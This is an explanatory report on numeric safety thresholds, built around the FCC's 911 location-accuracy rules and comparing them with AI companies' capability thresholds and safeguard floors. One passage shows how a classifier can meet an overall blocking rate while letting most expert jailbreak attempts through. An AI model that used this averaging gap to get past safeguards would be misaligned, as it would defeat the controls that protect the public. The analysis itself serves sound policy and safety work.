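# How to set numeric safety thresholds for AI, with the US 911 location-accuracy rules as the worked case

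## The 911 location rules and the thresholds AI regulators need

A numeric safety threshold is a figure in a rule that separates acceptable from unacceptable performance. When a technology's performance varies from one use to the next, the regulator also has to decide how often the technology must meet the figure, by what date, and what evidence will count. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has worked on a threshold of this kind since 1996. The FCC requires mobile phone companies to locate people who dial 911, the US emergency number, to within a set distance, for a set share of calls, by set dates.

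Legislators and AI companies want rules that take effect when an AI model becomes dangerously capable, or that keep unreliable systems out of work where their errors would hurt people. So far they have mostly written these rules in words. The FCC's 911 location rules are a long-running public example of a regulator using numbers instead. The agency published its figures with its reasons, companies objected on the record, and in 2025 the agency listed places where the results had fallen short.

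### Why a mobile call carries no address

A landline runs to one building, and the phone company keeps the address of each line in a database. When a 911 call comes in, the computer at the call centre looks up the caller's number and shows the address on the operator's screen, even if the caller cannot speak.

That lookup fails for a mobile phone, whose number leads only to a billing address. At the start of the call the network knows which antenna picked up the signal, but one antenna can serve callers several kilometres apart. During the call, either the phone has to work out its position from GPS satellite signals, or the network has to do so by comparing the phone's signal at several cell sites. For years the FCC set a different accuracy limit for each method. According to the Benton Institute's *FCC Strengthens E911 Location Accuracy for Wireless Services*, carriers that relied on the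 phone had to locate callers to within 50 to 150 metres, and carriers that relied on the network to within 100 to 300 metres, for specified shares of calls.

Either way, the call centre receives coordinates, which its staff must match to a building. An error of 50 metres can put the caller on the wrong side of the street, and latitude and longitude don't show which floor the caller is on. An ambulance crew would much rather have a street address with a floor and a flat or suite number, which the FCC calls a dispatchable location.

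### Who takes part

The accuracy rules bind the mobile phone carriers, which are AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon nationally and a larger number of regional and rural firms. Carriers deliver emergency calls to 911 call centres, which local governments usually run. Two groups argue the call centres' case before the FCC. One is APCO, the Association of Public-Safety Communications Officials, and the other is NENA, the National Emergency Number Association.

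Other companies sell location technology to the carriers, so they have an interest in strict rules. In comments summarised in the FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2010), the vendor S5 Wireless said that technology like its own could "easily achieve" the standards. Another vendor, Polaris Wireless, complained that the limits under discussion would not push carriers towards the best technology on the market. Groups representing small rural carriers expected prohibitive costs, because a carrier that locates phones from its antennas might have to build many extra sites solely for that purpose. Each party's estimate of what was feasible closely matched its financial interest.

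Makers of phones and phone operating systems control much of the technology, but the accuracy rules place the duty on carriers. In 2020 Verizon and AT&T asked the FCC to make device makers cooperate so that the carriers could meet their deadlines for reporting a caller's height. The FCC's draft inquiry *Modernizing the 911 Framework* (2026) mentions that request and describes device makers and software developers as increasingly central to how 911 calls begin, travel and connect.

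The parties also bargain over the rules. In November 2014 APCO, NENA and the four national carriers (Sprint was still independent) gave the FCC a joint plan, the Roadmap, with timetables for improving indoor location. An association of smaller carriers followed with a similar plan that gave its members more time. The FCC wrote much of both plans into its 2015 rules and added backstop requirements where it thought the plans left gaps.

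### How indoor calls became the problem

The United States had about 33 million mobile subscribers in 1996 and nearly 336 million mobile connections by the end of 2013, according to the FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2015). The share of American homes with only mobile phones rose from 15.8 percent at the end of 2007 to 44 percent in the first half of 2014. Younger adults and people living in or near poverty were more likely than other adults to live in such homes. By then most 911 calls came from mobile phones, and people made most of their mobile calls indoors.

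The FCC found that satellite location gave no accurate position for many indoor calls, particularly in cities, and San Francisco's emergency managers reported the worst trouble among adjacent high-rise buildings. Carriers proved their compliance with outdoor tests, so a carrier could satisfy the FCC while failing to locate its indoor callers. The agency admitted that its rules "provide no remedy" for poor performance indoors. The limits were as strict as before, but callers had moved indoors while carriers were still testing outdoors. An AI threshold tied to one set of tests could become ineffective in the same way once people put the model to new uses.

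### The orders from 1996 to 2025

Since 2007 the FCC has handled 911 location accuracy in a single proceeding, docket 07-114, and has given almost every order in it the same title. Its main decisions and latest proposal are listed below.

| Year | What the FCC did |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Ordered carriers to send the caller's number and antenna location first, and within five years the phone's position to within 125 metres for 67 percent of calls |
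| 1999 | Replaced the single distance with two pairs: 50 metres for 67 percent of calls and 150 metres for 95 percent where the phone finds the position, 100 and 300 metres for the same shares where the network does |
| 2007 | Required carriers to meet the limits within each call centre's area by September 2012; a federal court suspended the order in March 2008 |
| 2010 | Required carriers to meet the limits in each county or call centre area, in stages over eight years |
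| 2015 | Required a dispatchable location or a position within 50 metres for 40 percent of all mobile 911 calls by 2017, rising to 80 percent by 2021, and set the first deadlines for height |
| 2019 | Set the height limit at plus or minus 3 metres for 80 percent of indoor calls from phones that can supply a height |
| 2020 | Kept the 2021 and 2023 height deadlines for the largest markets, extended the duty to the whole country by April 2025, and required a dispatchable location wherever technically feasible from January 2022 |
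| 2025 (proposal) | Proposed heights measured from the ground, and test passes in every type of area separately |

The 2007 and 2010 decisions dealt with averaging. A carrier that pooled its results over a large territory could meet the limits overall and miss them badly in particular places. The Rural Cellular Association and T-Mobile challenged the 2007 order in court. In September 2008 the court sent it back to the FCC at the agency's request, after APCO and NENA had said they would accept measurement by county. The FCC issued the replacement in 2010, after two more years of proposals and comments.

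The FCC took longer to set a limit for height than for horizontal distance. In 2015 it had no height limit ready, so it told the national carriers to test the available technology and propose one. Their trade association, CTIA, suggested 5 metres, but the FCC chose 3 metres in a decision published as *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2020). A further order that year, also titled *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2020), rejected a late proposal to weaken the requirements.

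By 2025 carriers were sending heights, but call centres often could not use them. The FCC's proposal *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025) credits the rules since 2015 with significant improvements but also lists shortfalls. The heights were often imprecise or in an awkward format. Carriers report height above a reference ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so an operator cannot turn the figure into a floor without knowing the ground elevation at that spot. APCO had told the agency in January 2024 that few call centres had the resources even to explore what to do with such numbers. Doubts had also grown about whether the industry's test bed, the common set of sites and procedures for testing competing products, was open enough and resembled real conditions. Very few calls arrived with a dispatchable location, the form that call centres prefer.

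The FCC therefore proposed that carriers report height above ground level, and that each product pass the test bed separately in dense urban, urban, suburban and rural areas. APCO, NENA and the association of state 911 administrators would gain access to test data and the right to challenge a product's approval. The agency also asked whether it should require carriers to estimate the caller's floor.

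FCC commissioners approved the proposal 4–0 on 27 March 2025 (Communications Daily, *GPS and 911 Items Approved in Unanimous Votes by FCC*, 2025). APCO filed comments on 6 June (APCO, *Public Filings*), and a month later carriers urged caution (Communications Daily, *Carriers Question Need for Revised Wireless Location Accuracy Rules*, 2025). NENA's technology chief, Brandon Abley, told the news site StateScoop that the standards for next-generation 911, the internet-based replacement for the old emergency network, do not support height above ground, and that carriers and call centres would need years to adopt it. NENA would rather have the 911 system do the conversion to height above ground itself, using three-dimensional maps.

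The FCC does not appear to have acted on the proposal since, though it has acted on related matters. In May 2026 its public safety bureau allowed T-Mobile to use Europe's Galileo satellites alongside GPS, basing the permission on conditions from 2015 (FCC, *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements*, 2026). On 25 June the FCC (2026) adopted reliability rules for next-generation 911, having proposed rules on that subject at the same meeting as the location changes. In August the FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) listed docket 07-114 under "Long-Term Actions", but this is weak evidence of delay because the agenda puts every listed proceeding of the public safety bureau there, including the one on 911 reliability.

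In September the FCC circulated a draft inquiry into the whole 911 framework for a vote on the 30th. In it the FCC asks which services and devices 911 duties should cover. An inquiry of this sort gathers views without changing any rule, so the limits of 50 metres and 3 metres remained in place, as did the ellipsoid heights that call centres complained about.

### Two kinds of threshold for AI

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks built around such thresholds. A typical threshold is the point at which a model would give "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon, meaning real help beyond what that person could get without the model.

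A reliability threshold is a minimum rate at which an AI system must perform correctly under stated conditions. Medicine already has such thresholds. IDx-DR, later renamed LumineticsCore, is software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them. Before the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018, its maker ran a trial with targets fixed in advance. The software had to detect more than 85 percent of patients whose disease had passed the mild stage and correctly clear more than 82.5 percent of the rest.

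The 911 rules work like a reliability threshold, where a carrier wants a high score and must perform well to get one. With a capability threshold, a developer has an incentive to score low because it then avoids costly safeguards, and a low score may mean only that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. The FCC did not write its rules with AI in mind, so any lesson from them is an inference, which is fairly direct for AI reliability but needs a good deal of adjustment for dangerous capabilities.

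Recent AI laws also rely on thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, surveys several of them. California's SB 53 comes closest to a number, because it defines catastrophic risk by reference to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Those figures set the size of the disaster, but not how probable it must be, or how capable the model must be, before the risk counts. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to adopt and disclose safety frameworks for severe harms, but leaves the developers to set the levels. The EU AI Act prohibits a category of "unacceptable risk", and the code of practice for the most advanced models calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it.

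Company thresholds are no firmer. Jackson and colleagues call them "largely qualitative" and argue that a phrase like "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but cannot be enforced consistently. A developer and a regulator could read the same test results and disagree in good faith about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

There are good reasons for the vagueness. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how their machines might fail, but Jackson and colleagues think this is not true of general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. The harm from a dangerous ability also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves. The FCC had a much easier quantity to measure, because a surveyor can establish where a test phone is, and the error is the distance between that point and the reported one. Even so, after carriers validated their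 height technology in the test bed, call centres still received heights they could not use. A number makes it easier to check whether a company has complied, but the regulator may still have picked the wrong thing to measure.

### From a number to a working rule

A regulator therefore has to start by choosing what to count. It must set a metric, which is a quantity and its limit, such as "within 50 metres". It must also set a regulatory benchmark, which is the share of cases that have to meet the metric by a given date, such as 80 percent within six years. Then it has to find a defensible figure, which for AI is two separate tasks, because the probability of a catastrophe and the error rate of a diagnostic tool call for different reasoning and evidence.

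Companies have to prove that they meet the threshold. If each one designs its own test, the results cannot be compared, which is why the FCC insisted on an independent test bed. The regulator then sets deadlines, usually in stages and with extra time for small firms. Some companies will say that nobody can meet the deadlines, and the regulator has to judge that claim even though the companies know the technology far better. Once products are handling real 911 calls, or an AI system has real users, the regulator also has to decide what to do when a product that passed its tests does worse in service.

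## What a numeric threshold has to specify

By its last deadline, the FCC's 2015 rule required carriers to deliver either a dispatchable location or a position within 50 metres for 80 percent of all mobile 911 calls. Besides these two figures, carriers need to know which calls count, where and how the FCC will measure their performance, how long a phone may take to find its position, and what happens after a failure. If the regulator leaves any of these open, companies will decide it for themselves.

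### The elements of the 2015 rule

The 50-metre limit applies to the distance between the reported position and the caller's true position. A dispatchable location counts as a success without any measurement of distance. The carrier must still send coordinates with the address so that the call centre can check one against the other, but the FCC ignores those coordinates when it judges compliance.

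The 80 percent applies to all mobile 911 calls, a scope the carriers bargained over. In the industry's original Roadmap, the last two benchmarks covered only calls made over VoLTE, the technology that carries voice on 4G networks. After criticism, the carriers agreed to count every mobile call, but they also proposed lowering the five-year benchmark from 75 percent to 60. The FCC settled on 70. How demanding a percentage is depends on which calls it covers, so a regulator has to set both together.

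Measuring the error on a real call is difficult because nobody surveys where the caller was standing. The FCC therefore has carriers record which method located each call, such as satellite signals or Wi-Fi, and credits each method with its success rate in the test bed. Suppose a carrier locates 60 percent of its calls by satellite, 30 percent by Wi-Fi and the rest only by antenna, and these methods met the limit in 90, 70 and 0 percent of test calls. The carrier scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 = 75 percent, which passes the five-year benchmark but fails the final one. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the test sites match the places people call from.

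Carriers report these results from six cities and their surroundings, and certify that they use the same technology in the same way elsewhere. They are then presumed to comply. A call centre can challenge this presumption with data from its own area if it already collects all the location information the carrier offers. It must give the carrier 30 days' written notice, and can go to the FCC if the problem remains after 90 days. The rule sets no fixed penalty for missing a benchmark.

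### Time and confidence

The FCC set no time limit for the new benchmarks. In 2014 it had proposed counting an indoor position only if it arrived within 30 seconds. In 2015 it applied the 30-second limit only to the older outdoor rules, because carriers had not yet tested the newer indoor methods for speed.

Even the outdoor limit involves a choice about which calls count. The carrier may leave out a call that lasts less than 30 seconds if no adequate position arrives, but may count the call if one does. Suppose a carrier receives 100 calls, 20 of them short, and locates 60 of the long calls and 12 of the short ones. It has located 72 percent of callers, but it may drop the 8 short failures and report 72 out of 92, or 78 percent. The FCC wanted to reward fast methods and thought it unfair to penalise a carrier for a call that ended too soon, but the reported figure overstates the share of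 callers located.

Under a separate duty in the order, a carrier must report with each call, when the call centre asks for it, a radius within which the caller is 90 percent likely to be. Carriers had been using different confidence levels, so an operator could not tell whether a small radius meant a precise position or a less cautious calculation. The FCC set no maximum radius. A carrier that reports a radius of 400 metres at 90 percent confidence has met its reporting duty, and the operator knows not to rely on the position. The 80 percent benchmark describes a carrier's calls as a group, so an operator cannot use it to judge the position reported for a particular call.

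### One ring or two

The older outdoor rules set two distance limits. By 2014, according to the FCC, a carrier that relied on the phone to find its position had to locate 67 percent of calls to within 50 metres and 90 percent to within 150 metres. The second limit was there to restrict the error on calls less accurate than the ordinary ones covered by the first.

The FCC kept only the 50-metre ring for the new benchmarks. It reasoned that a search area of that size gave crews a reasonable chance of identifying the right building, while a larger one would be of little use for finding someone indoors. A 150-metre circle covers nine times the area, which in a city can mean several blocks. The two-ring rules stayed in force for outdoor tests.

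A single ring is simpler, but it treats a miss of 60 metres the same as a miss of 6 kilometres. The size of a miss mattered in tests around San Francisco in the winter of 2012–13. In dense urban areas, one technology located 67 percent of test calls within 117 metres, and another located the same share within 156 metres. At 90 percent of calls the order reversed, with the first at 400 metres and the second at 268. Neither was close to the 50-metre limit, but a regulator would have ranked them differently depending on which percentage it used. An AI rule that limits only how often a system makes mistakes has the same weakness, because it counts trivial and ruinous errors equally.

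### What a blended average hides

The most serious objection to the 2015 benchmarks was that they counted indoor and outdoor calls together. In 2014 the FCC had proposed an indoor-only requirement of 67 percent within two years and 80 percent within five, but the Roadmap, and then the rule, combined all calls. Public safety groups and technology vendors were among those who objected to the Roadmap. Critics of the blended benchmarks argued that carriers could meet them mainly by improving satellite location outdoors, without significantly helping indoor callers.

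The rule let carriers offset poor indoor results with good outdoor ones. If *h* is the share of calls made indoors, and *I* and *O* are the shares of indoor and outdoor calls located within 50 metres, then the overall score is *hI* + (1 − *h*)*O*. The table gives the share of indoor calls that a carrier must locate to meet the threshold if it locates 95 percent of outdoor calls. The 95 percent figure is an assumption, chosen to represent a carrier whose outdoor technology works well.

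| Benchmark for all calls | Needed if 50% of calls are indoors | Needed if 56% are indoors | Needed if 80% are indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | none | none | 26% |
| 50% | 5% | 15% | 39% |
| 70% | 45% | 50% | 64% |
| 80% | 65% | 68% | 76% |

The 56 percent figure comes from a 2011 study of where people make mobile calls, which the FCC cited. The 80 percent figure is a high case, taken from an estimate of the share of all smartphone use that happens indoors.

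With half of calls coming from indoors, a carrier could meet the 40 percent benchmark without locating any indoor callers, and the 50 percent benchmark by locating one in twenty of them. The final benchmark is much stricter, requiring carriers to locate 65 percent of indoor callers, but that is still slightly less than the 2014 proposal would have required four years earlier.

The FCC replied that records of real calls rarely show whether the caller was indoors, so an indoor benchmark based on them might be impractical. It valued live call data because carriers would, for the first time, be accountable for their performance on actual 911 calls as well as test calls. It also noted that satellite location sometimes works indoors, near a window or in a wooden house. In the San Francisco tests, satellite positioning had succeeded on 23 percent of indoor calls in urban areas and 11 percent in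 dense urban areas. The agency thought carriers would not rely on satellites alone with success rates this low, especially as more calls came from indoors.

The FCC's own figures support the critics on the early benchmarks. If those satellite fixes were all within 50 metres, a carrier with half its calls indoors would score 53 percent in dense urban areas, enough to pass the 50 percent benchmark with satellites alone. The FCC has the stronger argument on the last two benchmarks, because satellites alone would fall well short of them. The table also supports the FCC's point about the trend. As the share of calls made indoors grows, a carrier must locate a higher percentage of those calls accurately to meet the same overall benchmark.

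The FCC's 2014 proposal would have measured indoor performance in a test bed and used the results to enforce the indoor requirement. In 2015 the agency chose to rely on evidence from real calls instead, which meant giving up a separate indoor benchmark. To partly make up for this, it required carriers to measure success separately in dense urban, urban, suburban and rural test areas, and to break down their live data in a similar way where they could. But it used the live-data breakdown only for evaluation, so a poor result in one kind of area did not by itself breach the rule.

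### Floors and triggers

The FCC called its requirements "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that carriers must meet them and may exceed them. Reliability thresholds for AI are also floors, but a capability threshold is a trigger that a model crosses. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its then unreleased model Astra might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety framework, a level nobody had set as a goal for the model.

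This difference affects how to read a percentage. A carrier that locates 5 percent of its indoor callers is doing badly, but a model that enables 5 percent of untrained people to build a biological weapon is extremely dangerous. The share that matters for a trigger can be very small, and averaging over many kinds of user can hide it. The FCC could raise its floor from 40 to 80 percent over several years because locating some callers is better than locating none, but raising a trigger each year would allow more dangerous models before anyone had to act.

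The closest AI counterpart to the FCC's rising minimum is therefore the performance that a developer requires of its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an "if-then" pair of thresholds. Once a model reaches the threshold on a measure of risk, its safeguards must reach a threshold on a measure of their performance. If they cannot, the company should commit to pausing development or deployment.

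Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a floor of this sort. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the company promises classifiers "at least as robust as" its first generation. The classifiers screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. The promise rules out a decline from a known starting point but gives no figure for how many attacks the classifiers must stop.

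Adding a figure would bring back the problem of averages. If 95 percent of harmful requests were casual and 5 percent came from experts at jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards), a classifier that blocked 99 percent of the casual requests and 20 percent of the expert ones would block 95 percent overall. It would meet a 95 percent floor while letting through four in five of the expert requests, which matter most. These figures are invented, but the calculation is the same as for indoor calls. The AI case is also harder because attackers look for whatever the classifier misses, while 911 callers do not try to hide from the carrier.

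A safeguard floor can still rise, but as the model's abilities grow rather than on fixed dates. Anthropic's policy moves in this direction. It recommends that the whole industry have similar protections against novel weapons as against known ones, but "to a higher standard", so that even well-funded groups would be unlikely to get past them reliably.

### The same list for AI

The table below compares the 911 rule with one AI threshold of each kind. The reliability example is the pair of targets from the IDx-DR eye-disease trial, and the capability example is Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons.

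| Element | 911 horizontal rule | IDx-DR trial targets | Anthropic's weapons threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Distance from reported to true position | Whether the software's result is correct | Help in making and using a weapon |
| Limit | 50 metres | Correct or incorrect | "Significantly"; no figure |
| Share | 80 percent | Over 85 percent of patients with disease past the mild stage; over 82.5 percent of the rest | Blank |
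| Cases that count | All mobile 911 calls | Each group of patients separately | Users with, for example, an undergraduate science degree |
| Place or conditions | Six cities for reporting, any county for enforcement | The trial | Blank |
| Time allowed | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Confidence stated for each case | 90 percent, as a separate duty | Blank | Blank |
| What follows | Possible FCC enforcement after a failure | A failed trial, and a weaker case for authorisation | Stronger safeguards once a model crosses it |

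The IDx-DR targets avoid the blending problem by measuring accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients. If one patient in five has the disease, software that declares everyone healthy has an overall accuracy of 80 percent but finds nobody who needs treatment. The targets are weakest in the row for place or conditions, because they apply only to the trial and include no equivalent of the FCC's benchmarks for live calls.

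The weapons threshold specifies least in the middle rows. It identifies the kind of person who might misuse the model, but not how many would have to succeed, with what equipment or over what period. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed its thresholds. The gap is common across the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks, and all of them scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept.

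A complete numeric threshold specifies a severity, a probability and a unit of exposure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the US aviation standard that failures preventing safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An AI capability threshold uses what the model can do as a stand-in for all three.

Capability thresholds also need a baseline, which the 911 rule can do without. A model's "uplift" depends on what the model is compared with. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, the company's previous model, competitors' models or an earlier state of the world. A moving baseline can conceal a steady rise in risk. If five successive models each add 10 percent to the risk left by the one before, total risk rises by 61 percent, although no single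 step looks large. For novel weapons, Anthropic guards against this by comparing its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

Some AI capabilities can be given numeric thresholds. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated AI research as met if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The baseline is the faster of two rates: the one the company would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models. Progress compounds, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in the effective scale of training, a doubled rate brings an 81-fold gain. The company will also treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. These definitions specify the quantity, the limit and the baseline,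 but whether automation is a "plausible" cause is left to judgement, with no stated level of confidence.

The last row of the table, on consequences, is usually the most detailed for capability thresholds, but the consequences can change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to those recommendations alone while competitors move ahead.

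OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) left part of this row open. It has two levels, High and Critical, but the forum analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that it had yet to specify the responses to Critical thresholds. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework and working out its response when Astra might already have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

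## How the FCC chose 50 metres and 3 metres

The FCC based each limit on two sources. Fire, police and ambulance services told the agency how precise a location must be to help them find a caller, and tests of location products showed how precise a location could be. Choosing a number is easy when products already do better than responders need. In 2014 no tested product was that precise for indoor calls in cities. For height, the agency took more than five years to make a proposed figure binding.

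### Fifty metres and the right building

The 50-metre figure already applied to outdoor calls where the phone determined the location. In 2014 the FCC described its proposal as "rough" indoor location, a step towards reporting an address, floor and suite. It chose 50 metres because that accuracy would be meaningful to responders and carriers could achieve it soon.

The evidence on how accurately carriers could locate callers came mainly from tests of three products in San Francisco in 2012–13. The table shows the results for the most accurate product and the next best.

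| Type of area | Best product: 67% of calls within | Best product: 90% of calls within | Next best: 67% of calls within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense urban | 57 m | 102 m | 117 m |
| Urban | 63 m | 141 m | 198 m |
| Suburban | 29 m | 53 m | 75 m |
| Rural | 28 m | 45 m | 48 m |

The best product met the proposed standard of locating 67 percent of calls within 50 metres in suburbs and the countryside, and narrowly missed it in cities. TruePosition, a vendor that had not taken part in these tests, commissioned its own and reported 87 metres for 67 percent of urban calls. The FCC proposed the standard anyway, reasoning that a firm target with a two-year deadline would give carriers and vendors an incentive to meet it. It conceded that locating 80 percent of calls within 50 metres was not yet achievable, but thought it might be within five years.

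Public safety bodies overwhelmingly supported 50 metres, and some wanted a smaller figure. AT&T said the requirement was of "dubious value to public safety" in urban and dense urban areas. Carriers also said it would be better to concentrate on dispatchable location.

AT&T's objection has some force. A circle with a radius of 50 metres covers about 7,850 square metres, slightly more than a football pitch. That area can include several towers in a city centre, or seven or eight houses in a suburb of quarter-acre plots. The FCC never quantified the "reasonable likelihood" of identifying the building.

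The carriers' alternative, dispatchable location, was even less certain because it depended on a national database of indoor Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices that nobody had yet built. The FCC noted that the carriers' plan came with no guarantee of success, so it kept 50 metres as a fallback. Ten years later, very few calls were arriving with a dispatchable location, so most callers have depended on the fallback.

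The carriers had accepted the 50-metre figure by the time the FCC adopted it. The Roadmap counted any technology capable of 50-metre accuracy towards its benchmarks, and the FCC treated this as effectively adopting the standard. But the carriers had bargained over the percentages and which calls counted, so their agreement to the distance is weak evidence that they could have met the original proposal.

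The FCC cited several methods as evidence that the final benchmarks were achievable. NextNav, which runs radio beacons separate from the mobile networks, reported that its second-generation system was accurate to within 50 metres even in dense urban areas. Polaris, which matches a phone's radio measurements against a map of the local signals, claimed indoor accuracy of 30 to 40 metres. Other parties objected that NextNav had tested only a prototype and that Polaris had done little testing. Carriers could combine methods and had six years to reach 80 percent, so the benchmarks could be achievable even if some of these claims were wrong.

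### A height limit without a number

Most attempts to measure a caller's height have relied on the barometer in many smartphones. Near sea level, air pressure falls by about 0.12 hectopascals for each metre of height, so 3 metres corresponds to less than 0.4 hectopascals. Weather can shift the pressure by many times that amount in a day, and each phone's sensor has a slight error. A vendor has to correct for both before the reading gives a usable height.

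NextNav was the only vendor to test height in San Francisco, and the FCC has reported its early results in different ways:

- In one passage of its 2014 proposal, the FCC gave 2.9 metres for 67 percent of calls and 4.8 metres for 90 percent.
- In another passage of the same document it gave 2.9 metres for 90 percent, a figure it repeated in 2015.
- In 2019 the FCC wrote that the 2012 tests had put NextNav within 3 metres more than 67 percent of the time in dense urban, urban and rural areas. It added that NextNav had reported 3.2 metres for 80 percent of calls from its second-generation system in 2013.

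The first and third accounts are consistent, so the second is probably a mistake. The difference affects whether any product could already meet the final target in the FCC's 2014 proposal, which would have had carriers report height to within 3 metres for 67 percent of indoor calls in three years and 80 percent in five. If NextNav had already managed 2.9 metres for 90 percent, its product exceeded that target. On the more likely figures, the best product fell just short of it.

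The FCC based its proposed 3 metres on what responders needed. It said that a larger error could send crews to the wrong floor, and that 3 metres in effect required identifying the floor. But the working group that ran the San Francisco tests reported that even the best technologies had not consistently identified the right building and floor, and it did not expect this to change within one to two years.

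Carriers replied that the sensors were not accurate enough and that the industry would need years to standardise the corrections. The original Roadmap contained no height limit. Its signatories would have had to develop a height system only if they judged after three years that dispatchable location was off track. One company, iPosi, suggested a compromise target of 10 metres within two years.

In 2015 the FCC decided that the evidence was too disputed to set a number, but it settled almost everything else:

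- Within three years, carriers had to send call centres the raw pressure reading from any phone that could supply one. NENA had explained that a crew inside the building could compare it with the reading on their own device, since the weather affects both equally.
- Also within three years, the national carriers had to test height products in an independently run test bed and propose a limit. The FCC would invite public comment on the proposal and make the decision itself.
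- Within six years, the national carriers had to provide either dispatchable location or a height that met the approved limit in the 25 largest markets, and within eight years in the 50 largest.
- Without an approved limit, dispatchable location would be the only way to comply.

The last point gave the carriers a reason to return with a numeric height limit. They preferred dispatchable location, but if it failed and no height limit existed, they would have no lawful alternative.

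### Five metres or three

The carriers delivered their test results and proposal on 3 August 2018. NextNav had located 80 percent of its test calls to within 1.8 metres, and Polaris to within 4.8 metres. The carriers proposed a threshold of 5 metres for 80 percent of positions from phones with suitable barometers.

*Wireless Carriers Propose 911 Z-Axis Standard*, from NPSTC, a council of public safety communications groups, describes the carriers' reasoning. The testers had concluded that the limit must not favour one vendor and must be achievable throughout the carriers' networks. NextNav had not tested in rural areas or in Chicago, which the organisers had chosen for its severe weather. Polaris had tested everywhere, and the carriers' figure was roughly its result rounded up.

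A limit based on NextNav's 1.8 metres would have forced carriers to buy from a single supplier, while a limit based on Polaris's 4.8 metres would have required no improvement from anyone. Polaris had not corrected for each phone's sensor error during the tests, and said it had been following the test bed's instructions. It later reprocessed its data with a once-a-month correction and got 2.8 metres for 80 percent of calls. The FCC accepted the new figure, citing Michael Buehrer of Virginia Tech, who thought the continuous correction Polaris planned for real use would be at least as accurate.

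The FCC's case that two suppliers could meet 3 metres relied on Polaris's recalculation of its results after the test. A recalculation is weaker evidence than a test, and the recalculated result met the limit by only 0.2 metres. The testers gave it some support, writing that Polaris's original results might understate what it could achieve. Polaris and the testers attributed most of the error to the phones' sensors, while NextNav attributed it to the weather. If the sensors were the main cause, accuracy in service would depend on correcting millions of individual phones, which the carriers gave in their letter as a reason for more testing.

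Public safety organisations unanimously opposed 5 metres. APCO said a 5-metre error could put the caller up to two floors above or below the reported position. APCO and NENA both argued that such a loose limit would discourage carriers from investing in anything better. In December 2018 the carriers and CTIA changed their position. They still wanted more testing, but said that certainty about the limit would help them meet the 2021 and 2023 deadlines.

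In March 2019, the FCC proposed a vertical accuracy limit of 3 metres for 80 percent of indoor calls. Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel dissented because she thought the proposal did not go far enough to ensure that responders could find callers, according to NPSTC's *FCC Proposes Z-Axis Accuracy Metric for 911 Calls*. The FCC adopted the limit that November, although several technology companies had asked for a delay or a less strict start.

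### How often 3 metres finds the right floor

The FCC acknowledged that its 3-metre limit would not always identify the floor. Storeys average 3.1 to 3.9 metres high, so a range of 3 metres above and below a phone halfway up a storey extends into the adjacent floors. The agency still expected the limit to give a reasonable basis for identifying the correct floor "in most cases".

A rough calculation shows how far that holds. It assumes that a product's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the phone is halfway up a 3.5-metre storey, and the call centre knows the exact height of every floor. The reported height then falls on the right floor whenever the error is less than 1.75 metres up or down. The table gives the results for a product that meets each limit for exactly 80 percent of calls.

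| Limit for 80% of calls | Reported height on the right floor | On the right floor or the next one up or down |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 35% | 82% |
| 3 m | 55% | 98% |
| 2 m | 74% | over 99% |
| 1 m | 98% | over 99% |

On these assumptions, 3-metre accuracy gives the right floor only slightly more than half the time, though it is rarely off by more than one floor. With 5-metre accuracy, the reported floor is wrong about two times in three, and off by at least two floors in nearly one call in five. The public safety groups were therefore right that 5 metres was too loose. A product as accurate as NextNav's would find the right floor nearly 80 percent of the time. In testing, 94 percent of NextNav's positions fell within 3 metres, whereas a bell curve predicts 97 percent, so its real errors had a slightly longer tail.

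Some public safety commenters, including the emergency telephone authority in Boulder, Colorado, wanted a 2-metre threshold, which NextNav's overall result in the table seemed to make possible. But the FCC looked at the dense urban results separately because callers there are most likely to be in tall buildings. In those areas NextNav's estimates were within 2.5 metres for 80 percent of calls, and Polaris's recalculated figure for all areas was 2.8 metres. The FCC concluded that 2 metres was premature.

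When the FCC adopted the 3-metre limit, it also asked whether to tighten it to 2 metres over about five years, and whether 1 metre might be feasible later. The fire chiefs' association had recommended narrowing the limit over a similar period. The limit is still 3 metres seven years later.

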